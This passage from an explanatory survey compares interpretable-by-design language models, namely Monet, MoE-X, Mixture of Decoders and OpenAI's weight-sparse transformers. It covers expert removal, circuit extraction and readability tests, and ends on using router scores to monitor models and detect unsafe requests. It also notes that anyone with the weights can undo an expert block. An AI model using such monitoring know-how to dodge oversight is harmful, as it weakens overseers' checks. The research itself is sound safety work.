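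Researchers tested whether more experts means narrower experts in image classifiers with 1,000 categories. They switched off one expert at a time and recorded what share of its accuracy each category lost. Removing an ideal expert would eliminate all accuracy on one category and leave the rest unchanged. The score is the distance from that ideal, so an ideal expert scores 0 and one whose removal wipes out two categories scores 1. The average score improved steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. With 32, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. Part of this trend is arithmetic, because giving each category its own expert requires at least 1,000 experts.

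The evidence from language models is thin. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model predicted text almost as well as a dense one (a loss of 2.886 or 2.893, depending on the version, against 2.876). But the researchers gave only examples to show that its experts specialise, such as an expert for compound adjectives.

### Monet builds 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, went much further. Each layer of their model has 262,144 experts, and each expert is a tiny feed-forward network with two halves. The bottom half reads the token's vector and computes a few neurons, and the top half turns those neurons into an update. Leaving out fixed offsets, the expert with bottom half i and top half j is

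Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x)

where σ is the activation function. A layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, and any bottom can pair with any top, so there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the token's vector has 2,048 numbers and each expert has 16 neurons:

- one complete expert: 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 parameters
- 262,144 separate experts: 17.2 billion parameters per layer
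- 512 halves of each kind: 33.6 million parameters per layer

Doubling the number of halves would double the parameters but quadruple the number of experts.

The halves contain 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons in total, as many as an ordinary dense layer of this width. An explanatory post, *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers Explained*, therefore describes the design as an ordinary feed-forward network with forced sparsity and a reshuffling step in the middle, which lets top half 3 use neurons computed by bottom half 1.

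One router selects the bottom halves of experts and another the top halves, and every selected bottom runs with every selected top. So a token that needs experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) would also get (1, 2) and (2, 1). Monet reduces this problem by using several pairs of routers, eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter version, so that one pair can select (1, 1) and another (2, 2).

Monet saves no computation, because it computes every neuron for every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero. Even when four layers share each routing decision, the 1.4-billion-parameter model needs 8% more computation than its dense counterpart. Companies adopted ordinary mixtures of experts for efficiency, but that is not a reason to adopt Monet.

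Park and colleagues trained models with up to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and trained dense models of similar size on the same data for comparison. They also tried splitting the experts the other way, so that each half supplies half of the neurons and half of the update, and this version did better. Its average over eight benchmarks was still 0.6–1.0 points below the dense models, or 0.7–1.7 points when the prompt contained five worked examples. With worked examples, the largest model had the largest gap.

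Their direct evidence that the experts are readable is a set of examples, such as an expert for US states and another for "Bay" in "Bayesian". According to the explanatory post, they never measured how many experts are this clear. Some published examples are not clear at all. One expert labelled "Biology" responds to the letters "tort" in tortoise, torture and tortilla. Seven of the ten strongest tokens for the "Bay Areas" expert are "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities. Park and colleagues also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts, and its descriptions of an expert for cartilage were mostly about membranes. They acknowledge that they have not tested these descriptions quantitatively.

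### Removing a subject, a programming language or toxic text

Removal experiments provide stronger evidence. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router gave it at least twice as much weight on that subject as on any other. They then switched off all the experts for one subject, 2.2% of the total on average, and tested the model on 14 groups of MMLU questions. For comparison, they removed neurons from a dense model, experts from OLMoE, and sparse-autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2. These are the changes in percentage points, averaged over the 14 subjects:

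| Model | Removed subject | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense model, 1.3 billion | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 with autoencoders | −4.2 | −4.0 |

The row for Gemma is misleading. Inserting the autoencoders lowered the scores by 3.9 points before the researchers suppressed any features, so the suppression did almost nothing. The OLMoE comparison is also weak. None of its experts met the criterion for belonging to a subject, so the researchers removed the most active ones. The dense model is the best baseline, although the researchers removed about 6% of its neurons per subject, which probably explains some of the extra damage.

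Removing experts from Monet had selective effects but left most of the knowledge in place. Before any removal, the model scored only 25–48%, and guessing gives 25%. Its biology score fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, a loss of less than a third of its margin over guessing. Its mathematics score started at 25.3%, so there was almost no measurable knowledge to remove, yet it still fell by 3.1 points. The 4.1-point drop in engineering is six questions out of 145.

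The results for programming languages are much clearer. Park and colleagues trained a separate Monet on code and removed the experts for one language at a time. The scores are percentages of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests:

| Language removed | Before | After | Average change in the other five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
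| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |

With 100 attempts per problem, a score near 1% means the model has almost completely stopped producing working Python. It may still know how to solve the problems. After the removal, it answered one Python task with a shell script and another with something close to C. The experts seem to hold the vocabulary and syntax of a programming language, which a router can recognise from single tokens, much as routers easily separate human languages with different scripts. The researchers did not repeat this test on a dense model.

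Switching off experts whose routing scores correlated with toxicity reduced toxic text. With all experts active, 93% of provocative prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Removing 4.1% of the experts cut this to 77% without lowering benchmark scores, and removing 14.4% cut it to 56% but lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 points. The method responds to words as much as to attitudes. One expert responds to "diseases", "infections" and "cancers" in ordinary health advice, yet its correlation with toxicity is 0.34, well above even the most cautious removal threshold of 0.2. In one example, removing experts replaced a swear word with a suggestion to build airplanes and shoot at them.

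In all these experiments, "removing" an expert deletes no parameters. Each of its halves also belongs to 511 other experts, so the researchers can only block that pairing. A Monet researcher quoted in the discussion under the post said that blocking requires the model to compute every pairing explicitly, which takes more memory and computation than normal use. Anyone with the weights could also remove the block.

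### MoE-X treats the experts as one wide network

MoE-X aims at readable neurons instead of readable experts, and has only eight experts per layer. Its designers, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, first rewrite an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer. Let zⱼ be the neurons of expert j, Wⱼ the matrix that turns them into an update, and gⱼ the router's weight. Then

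y = Σ gⱼ Wⱼ zⱼ = W z

where W places all the matrices Wⱼ side by side, and z is one long list of all the neurons, each multiplied by its expert's weight. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons, z has 16,384 entries. If two experts run, the other six have a weight of zero, so at least 12,288 of the entries are zero. The output is exactly the same as before.

In this form, the layer is a single wide, sparse network. In trials with small chess models, Yang and colleagues found that wider layers make neurons more readable, and that sparser activations usually do too. A mixture of experts adds width with little extra computation, but it creates sparsity only by leaving whole experts unused, so nearly all the neurons inside a selected expert can still be active. Many language models use the GELU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns negative inputs into small numbers instead of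 zeros. With GELU, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two selected experts were non-zero. MoE-X uses ReLU, which leaves only about 313 active.

Its router lowers this to 166 by favouring the experts in which the fewest neurons will fire. Counting these neurons would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the experts' weights. For each number in the token's vector, the router calculates the mean and standard deviation of the weights that connect that number to the expert's neurons, and models these weights as a bell curve.

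Take a token with the vector (1, 2) and two experts. In both experts, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.6 for the token's first coordinate and 0.4 for its second. Expert A's weights have means of −0.2 and −0.4, so the average input to its neurons is −0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −1, with a variance of 0.6² × 1² + 0.4² × 2² = 1. A bell curve with this mean and variance is above zero 16% of the time, so about 325 of the 2,048 neurons should fire. Expert B's means are 0.3 and −0.4, which give an average input of −0.5 and about 632 firing neurons. The router selects A over B because fewer of A's neurons should fire. In tests, the estimate tracked the true count closely. Because the scores come from the experts' own weights, training that raises an expert's score also makes its activations sparser.

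### A chessboard as an answer key

Chess makes readability easier to measure because the correct description of the position is known. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next character in written records of games. The models never receive a picture of the board, but they need to track the position. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, a position can be described by 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

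They used two scores. Coverage is the F1 score of the single neuron that best detects each property, averaged across properties. Reconstruction is the F1 score of the whole board as predicted in new games, using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property. Suppose two neurons signal the white knight on f3, each in a different half of the cases, and neither gives a false alarm. The best single neuron has an F1 of 0.67, but together they reconstruct the property perfectly. Reconstruction therefore rewards reliable neurons even when detecting a property takes several of them.

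| Model | Prediction error | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, other split | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

The ordinary mixture scored higher than the dense model, which fits Herbst and colleagues' claim that neurons in ordinary experts are easier to read. The router did not select the test positions here, since every neuron was tested on the same ones. However, coverage takes the best of 16,384 neurons for the mixtures and the best of only 4,096 for the dense model, which favors the mixtures. In the earlier trials, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X, although the training may have differed.

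MoE-X's changes improved reconstruction but hardly affected coverage. Most of the gain came from ReLU, which raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829 when added to the ordinary mixture. The new router added another 0.011.

MoE-X also had a head start, because its experts began as copies of a trained dense network. Without this, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model that received extra training. Yang and colleagues argue that the experts would otherwise be undertrained, since each trains on only a quarter of the tokens. That is reasonable, but the high score then depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. They do not state whether the ordinary mixture and Monet got the same head start.

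Monet did worse than the dense model on both scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that its paired halves prevent experts from working independently. But they scored neurons rather than experts, so their result does not directly test the claim by Monet's designers that its experts are readable.

The researchers trained two sizes of MoE-X on ordinary text, the larger with 555 million active parameters. It predicted text about as well as a standard mixture-of-experts model and better than a dense GPT-2. This time the dense model had only 354 million parameters, so the comparison favoured the mixtures.

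The readability test was stricter than most. A language model described each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons based on 20 passages. A language model then used the description to distinguish 100 passages that activated the neuron from 100 that did not. The activating passages ranged from weak to strong, which avoids the bias of labeling an expert only by its strongest passages. The smaller MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on the small GPT-2, and the larger MoE-X did better. The second comparison put the autoencoder at a disadvantage because it was trained on a smaller model, but the autoencoder also made GPT-2's predictions much worse, whereas MoE-X's neurons are part of the model itself.

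The described neurons mostly detect the form of text, such as ordinal numbers, currency symbols and times of day. The experts that contain them still combine neurons for different patterns. For example, Expert 2 in the smaller model has neurons for times of day, hyphenated words and repeated punctuation marks.

### Replacing layers in a model that already works

Training a large model from scratch in an unfamiliar design is expensive. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, instead replace the feed-forward layers of finished models with a new layer, the Mixture of Decoders, which they train to imitate the original. It first computes ordinary hidden neurons z, all of them active, and turns them into a base update. A router then selects a few experts, each of which is just a list of multipliers for the entries of that update:

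y = (Σ aₙ cₙ) ∗ (Dᵀ z)

Here Dᵀz is the base update, cₙ is expert n's list, aₙ is its weight, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose the base update is (2, 3, 1), and two experts with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have the lists (1, 0.5, 2) and (0, 2, 1). The combined multipliers are (0.6, 1.1, 1.6), so the output is (1.2, 3.3, 1.6).

Each expert is so small that a single layer of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, can have 86,015 of them. Together, the experts still make a layer much larger. In the smallest model, a layer grew from 4.7 million parameters to 37.7 million.

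The natural alternative is a transcoder, a wide layer that also imitates the original layer but activates only a few neurons at a time. Oldfield and colleagues compared the two at equal size in four models, and their expert layer preserved the model's predictions better at every level of sparsity. This is because a transcoder with 32 active neurons can only add up 32 fixed directions, whereas each expert can still use the full range of the base update.

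Their experts were about as readable as the transcoder's neurons, so the design improved accuracy but not readability. The researchers tested readability by looking for single experts that detect known categories, such as types of news. They also amplified one expert at a time while the model wrote short texts, and had two language models rate whether the texts shared a theme. However, to know what an expert for sports news does when it runs, a person would also have to understand the base update, which comes from thousands of dense neurons that nobody has described.

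### Are a quarter of a million small parts easier to understand?

The 1.4-billion-parameter version of Monet has 6.3 million experts across its 24 layers, about a thousand times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model. Spending one minute on each would take a person about 52 years of full-time work. Language models can write the descriptions, as they already do for autoencoder features, but someone still has to use those descriptions. If 32 experts run per layer, as in the main tests of the Mixture of Decoders, a 24-layer model uses 768 experts on a single token.

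Small experts are most useful for finding the parts of a model involved in a specific behaviour. Park and colleagues found the experts for Python without understanding the millions of others. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* reports on a classifier that often got the hair colour of blond men wrong. The fix was to adjust the output of the experts that were active on such pictures, which didn't require describing what those experts did. Accuracy for this group rose from 41% to 85%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. Small experts help much less with questions about everything the model might do, because the answer could depend on any combination of them.

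The large number of experts is also partly nominal, because they share parameters. Monet forms the 262,144 experts in each layer by pairing 1,024 halves. Each expert uses 65,536 parameters, but the layer stores only 33.6 million, or 128 per expert. Each parameter therefore serves 512 experts, and an engineer who edits one half changes all 512. The other two designs with resource-efficient experts share parameters similarly. These experts are poor modules by Parnas's standard, since no one can replace one without affecting others. If each half had a clear meaning, it would make more sense to describe the 1,024 halves than the 262,144 pairs, but Park and colleagues did not examine the halves separately.

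A combination of small experts can also have a meaning that none of them has alone. In the discussion of *Interpretable by Construction*, a report on a project that builds on Monet, a commenter gives the example of two experts that usually run together. The first alone could stand for "dog", the second alone for "cat", and both at once for "bird". This would be superposition with experts in place of neurons, and descriptions of the individual experts would be wrong whenever both ran. The project's author suggests checking whether pairs of experts run together more often than their separate frequencies predict. This would find many such combinations, but it would also flag experts that run together only because their subjects are related, such as chemistry and laboratory equipment.

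Very large numbers of experts are also harder to train. Gao and colleagues warn that routing becomes more sensitive, so some experts receive too many inputs and others hardly any. The usual remedy, load balancing, conflicts with the aim of the design because it makes experts for rare subjects handle other subjects too.

A hierarchy might combine the advantages of large and small parts. The experimental models in *Interpretable by Construction* group tiny experts into pools, which learned without labels to specialise in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. A person could start with the pools and examine individual experts only where the details matter. However, the models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the author says the experts inside the pools have not yet been shown to have single meanings.

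## Do sparse connections give clearer parts than separate experts?

A mixture of experts limits which parts of a model run on a token, but it leaves the connections inside each part dense. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, every neuron of a selected expert reads all 2,048 numbers in the token's vector, so a full account of why it fired would have to cover 2,048 connections. A weight-sparse model limits the connections instead. All its layers run on every token, but training holds most of the weights at zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. (A weight here is a single number in one of the model's matrices, not the share that a router gives an expert.)

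Weight sparsity also differs from activation sparsity, in which each neuron or feature is active only occasionally. The first attempts to make language models interpretable by design focused on activations.

### Softmax linear units

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic changed the function that computes a layer's neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, multiplied each neuron's input by its softmax share:

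SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Strong neurons then suppress weak ones. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favours features that are each represented by a single neuron of their own.

The change alone made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller, but an extra rescaling step after the function restored their performance. The researchers then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from, spending a minute or two on each. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons with an apparent meaning rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

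The rescaling step probably brought back some of the superposition. It enlarges small activations, so later layers can still use features that are spread over many neurons and almost invisible to someone inspecting the neurons before the step. Elhage and colleagues examined one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after rescaling than before. They later said their test was a poor guide for designing architectures because it covered only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly.

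### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while restricting the connections within them. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix contains the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −1.2, 0.2 and 0.05, and only two may be nonzero. Training keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.9 and −1.2, and sets the rest to zero. The next step can still change all six, so a zeroed weight returns if its update is large enough. The limit starts loose and usually tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point, because some activation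 sparsity helped.

A model with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, since every later neuron that uses the concept would need a connection to each of them. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better.

### Finding the circuit for one task

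A circuit is a set of neurons and connections that together carry out a task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit for each one:

1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream.
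2. They fixed each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text.
3. They trained the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. They selected the smallest set of nodes that reached a target error of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

They did the same with a dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task error.

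When the researchers fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. Performance on the task collapsed when they fixed only the circuit's nodes, which showed that the circuit was also necessary. The evidence for necessity is stronger because the search had selected the nodes for passing the sufficiency test.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

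Python accepts single or double quotation marks around text, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

Two neurons in the earliest feed-forward layer process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head moves this information to the end of the text. The first neuron determines which token the head attends to, and the second determines what it copies. A positive value of the second neuron makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

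The parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

A second circuit allowed a harder test because its mechanism could be used to predict the model's mistakes. The task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if it is a list inside a list. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat.

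The full model did make this mistake on long lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained unmatched ones. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The researchers used their account of the circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs, which is better evidence of readability than a plausible description of a neuron.

However, Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit was also less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

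### Can pruning find circuits that the model doesn't use?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the third. But Drori found four signs that the circuits may not show what the full model computes:

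- **Nonsense tasks.** One task was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
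- **Changed roles.** One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
- **Different generalisation.** In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned on examples in which the two people had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits simply chose the opposite gender to the second person's, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right.

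The final rescaling step causes a problem here too. With most nodes switched off, the model's last vector is shorter, so the rescaling enlarges whatever the few remaining nodes contribute. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, but with them the circuit for the simple choice between "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes. The criticism therefore doesn't fully apply to the OpenAI circuits. The bracket circuit in particular correctly predicted failures of the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values taken from other text instead of its average.

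Drori points out that these results count against the pruning method, not against sparse training. One reply to the post proposes a stricter method, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to switch off, so that a circuit could no longer depend on a convenient combination of missing nodes.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could predict where in ordinary text a single weight matters. Their paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used neither pruning nor tasks.

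The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short program that marks certain tokens, such as every "import" or "from". The researchers used two checks to compare a description with the weight's effect. In the recovery check, they restored the weight only on the marked tokens and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the inverse check, they restored it everywhere else, which should repair almost nothing if the description is accurate.

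Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Restoring it on the marked tokens lowers the error to 2.0001, and restoring it only on the others lowers it to 2.0009:

recovery = 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9

inverse = 1 − 0.0009/0.0010 = 0.1

A description passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The two numbers sum to 1 whenever the weight's effects at different points in the text add together, so the second check adds information only when those effects interact. A description that marked every token would pass both checks, but it would fail a further condition that a description may mark at most half of the tokens.

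The researchers applied the method to OpenAI's sparse code model, to Drori's sparse and dense models, which share an architecture, and to Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful description. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
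| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, and the sparse one has about six times as many explainable weights as the dense one. Part of the gap may arise because dense models are harder to measure. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so the score is noisier and less likely to count as reliable. But anyone trying to understand the dense model weight by weight would face the same problem.

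Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that a short program about nearby tokens can't express. The descriptions also cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes. But they can be more precise than a description of a whole neuron. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

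### A hundred to a thousand times the computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. The zero weights save little because AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip, but they can't work efficiently when the nonzero weights are scattered. Training also has to compute updates for the zero weights, since some may become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but don't think weight-sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

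Size is another limit, as Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gave the same limit. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million weights, so ten of its 6,144 experts have about 47 million.

### Bridges to a dense model

Because of these drawbacks, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took a dense model that was already trained, trained a sparse model alongside it, and connected the two with bridges before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

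Besides training for accurate translation, the researchers ran hybrids that start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other. They trained the sparse model so that these hybrids made the same predictions as the dense model. This pushes the sparse model to do similar work at each layer, rather than produce the same outputs through different computations.

In the first test, they gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to translate this change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. In the second test, they edited a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

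These are two hand-picked edits to a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The edits show that the dense model uses information matching the sparse model's channels, but not that it computes that information with the same circuit. The researchers suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, which would take much less compute than covering everything a large model can do.

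### Extracting sparse connections after training

Ordinary dense models may not need to be paired with a sparse one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of a dense model's own neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read if each neuron has many connections.

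Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, therefore rewrote the connections of finished models. They approximate a dense matrix W by the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A B

This creates a row of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads a limited set of inputs through A and writes to a limited set of outputs through B. Suppose a unit reads input 3 with a weight of 2 and input 7 with a weight of −1, and writes to output 5 with a weight of 0.5. If the two inputs are 4 and 2, the unit's value is 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6, and it adds 3 to output 5. Researchers can then keep or remove units to find a circuit, as they would with neurons.

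The method needs only a small sample of text to identify the inputs that the approximation has to handle well. Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in GPT-2 and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. On tasks such as choosing the right pronoun, their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits from transcoders, which are wide layers trained to imitate a feed-forward layer.

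Errors build up when the method replaces many matrices at once. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2 and compared the result with a weight-sparse model that they trained from scratch:

| Model | Nonzero weights | Text used, in tokens | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposed GPT-2 | 26.8 million | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| The same, after adjusting the nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
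| Weight-sparse model trained from scratch | 26.8 million | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The adjusted version matched the weight-sparse model with less than 1% of the training text. That figure excludes the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2, so the saving applies only when a trained model already exists. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the weight-sparse model hardly hurt performance, or even improved it, while the decomposed model's circuits passed this test.

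The comparison doesn't show that decomposition can replace OpenAI's design. Both models had about 68% of their weights at zero, whereas the quotation-mark circuit comes from a project whose sparsest models had 99.9% at zero. There is also little evidence that people can interpret the new units. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units the researchers describe seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning. They also replaced only one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model.

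### Sparse weights compared with experts

None of these studies compared weight-sparse models with mixtures of experts directly, and the two lines of research measure readability differently. The broad contrast is still clear:

| | Mixtures of experts | Weight-sparse models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is sparse | The parts that run on a token | The connections between parts |
| Computation compared with an equally capable dense model | Less | 100 to 1,000 times more |
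| Largest models | Trillions of parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Best explanations so far | When an expert runs, and which features it contributes to | How a few simple tasks work, step by step |

Sparse connections give more readable parts than separate experts. Even a well-described expert is still a dense network inside, whereas we can follow each step of the quotation-mark circuit from the opening mark to the answer. But the tasks studied in weight-sparse models are much simpler than anything people use a large mixture of experts for, and larger circuits would be harder to follow even if every connection were clear.

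The parts of a weight-sparse model are less separate than experts are. The model has no built-in boundaries between parts, so researchers have to search for each circuit, and circuits for different tasks can share nodes. Gao and colleagues report how much deleting a circuit reduces performance on its own task, but not whether it reduces performance on other tasks, so their results don't show that circuits are independent.

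Limiting how many neurons are active at once can also make them readable, even without sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, keeping its connections dense but allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on a token. In a test like the one for MoE-X, descriptions of 100 random neurons were used to predict whether a passage activated them. The predictions were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, 67% for an equally wide dense model, and 50% for guessing.

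This suggests that mixtures of experts may select parts that are too large. A router in Qwen3-30B-A3B switches on 768 neurons at a time, whereas this model selects neurons individually. This explanation fits the earlier finding that MoE-X gained most of its readability from leaving neurons inactive inside its experts. Selecting single neurons saves little computation, however, because the model must calculate every neuron's input before picking the eight strongest.

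Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons, but each one explains the prediction of a single word in a single prompt. The OpenAI circuits have to work for every example of a task, a harder requirement that makes them more useful for predicting what a model will do on new examples.

Gao and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of sparsity in weight-sparse mixtures of experts, where a router selects a few experts and each expert has few connections. They expect this to reduce the compute needed and to let a model have more nonzero weights in total without returning to superposition, since the model would use only some of its weights on each token.

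## Does modular structure help people oversee a model?

To oversee a model, it might be enough to notice which abilities it is using, remove a dangerous ability, or find faults before release. These tasks may not require an explanation as detailed as the circuit for closing a quotation mark. Gao and colleagues write in their survey that routing provides "a clear and traceable computational pathway", which sounds useful for all three. So far, the evidence that modular structure helps is strongest for removing abilities, mixed for noticing which ones are in use, and missing for finding faults.

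### Noticing which abilities are in use

EMO groups its experts by subject. Its designers, Wang, Bhagia and Min, suggest that a developer might want to look more closely if a model answers a maths question while strongly using its experts for creative writing or low-quality web text. They did not test the idea, and no later test seems to have appeared.

The signal would carry some information even in ordinary mixture-of-experts models, because most of the neurons that Zhou and colleagues linked to a single domain were in a minority of the experts. But harmless mismatches would be common, because a maths problem about a bus journey is partly a story and many experts serve several unrelated functions. Suppose 100 of a million answers are faulty, and an alarm based on the signal flags 90% of the faulty answers and 1% of the others. It would flag 90 faulty answers and 9,999 good ones. It would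 also miss a wrong answer to a maths problem if the model used its maths experts to reach it.

Researchers have had more success when they ignored what the experts are supposed to do and trained a detector on examples. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, did this for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, two mixture-of-experts models that process images and text. Their detector is a linear classifier that uses the router scores from every layer at the last token of a request to predict whether the request is unsafe. Some test requests combined an image and a question that were harmless separately but not together.

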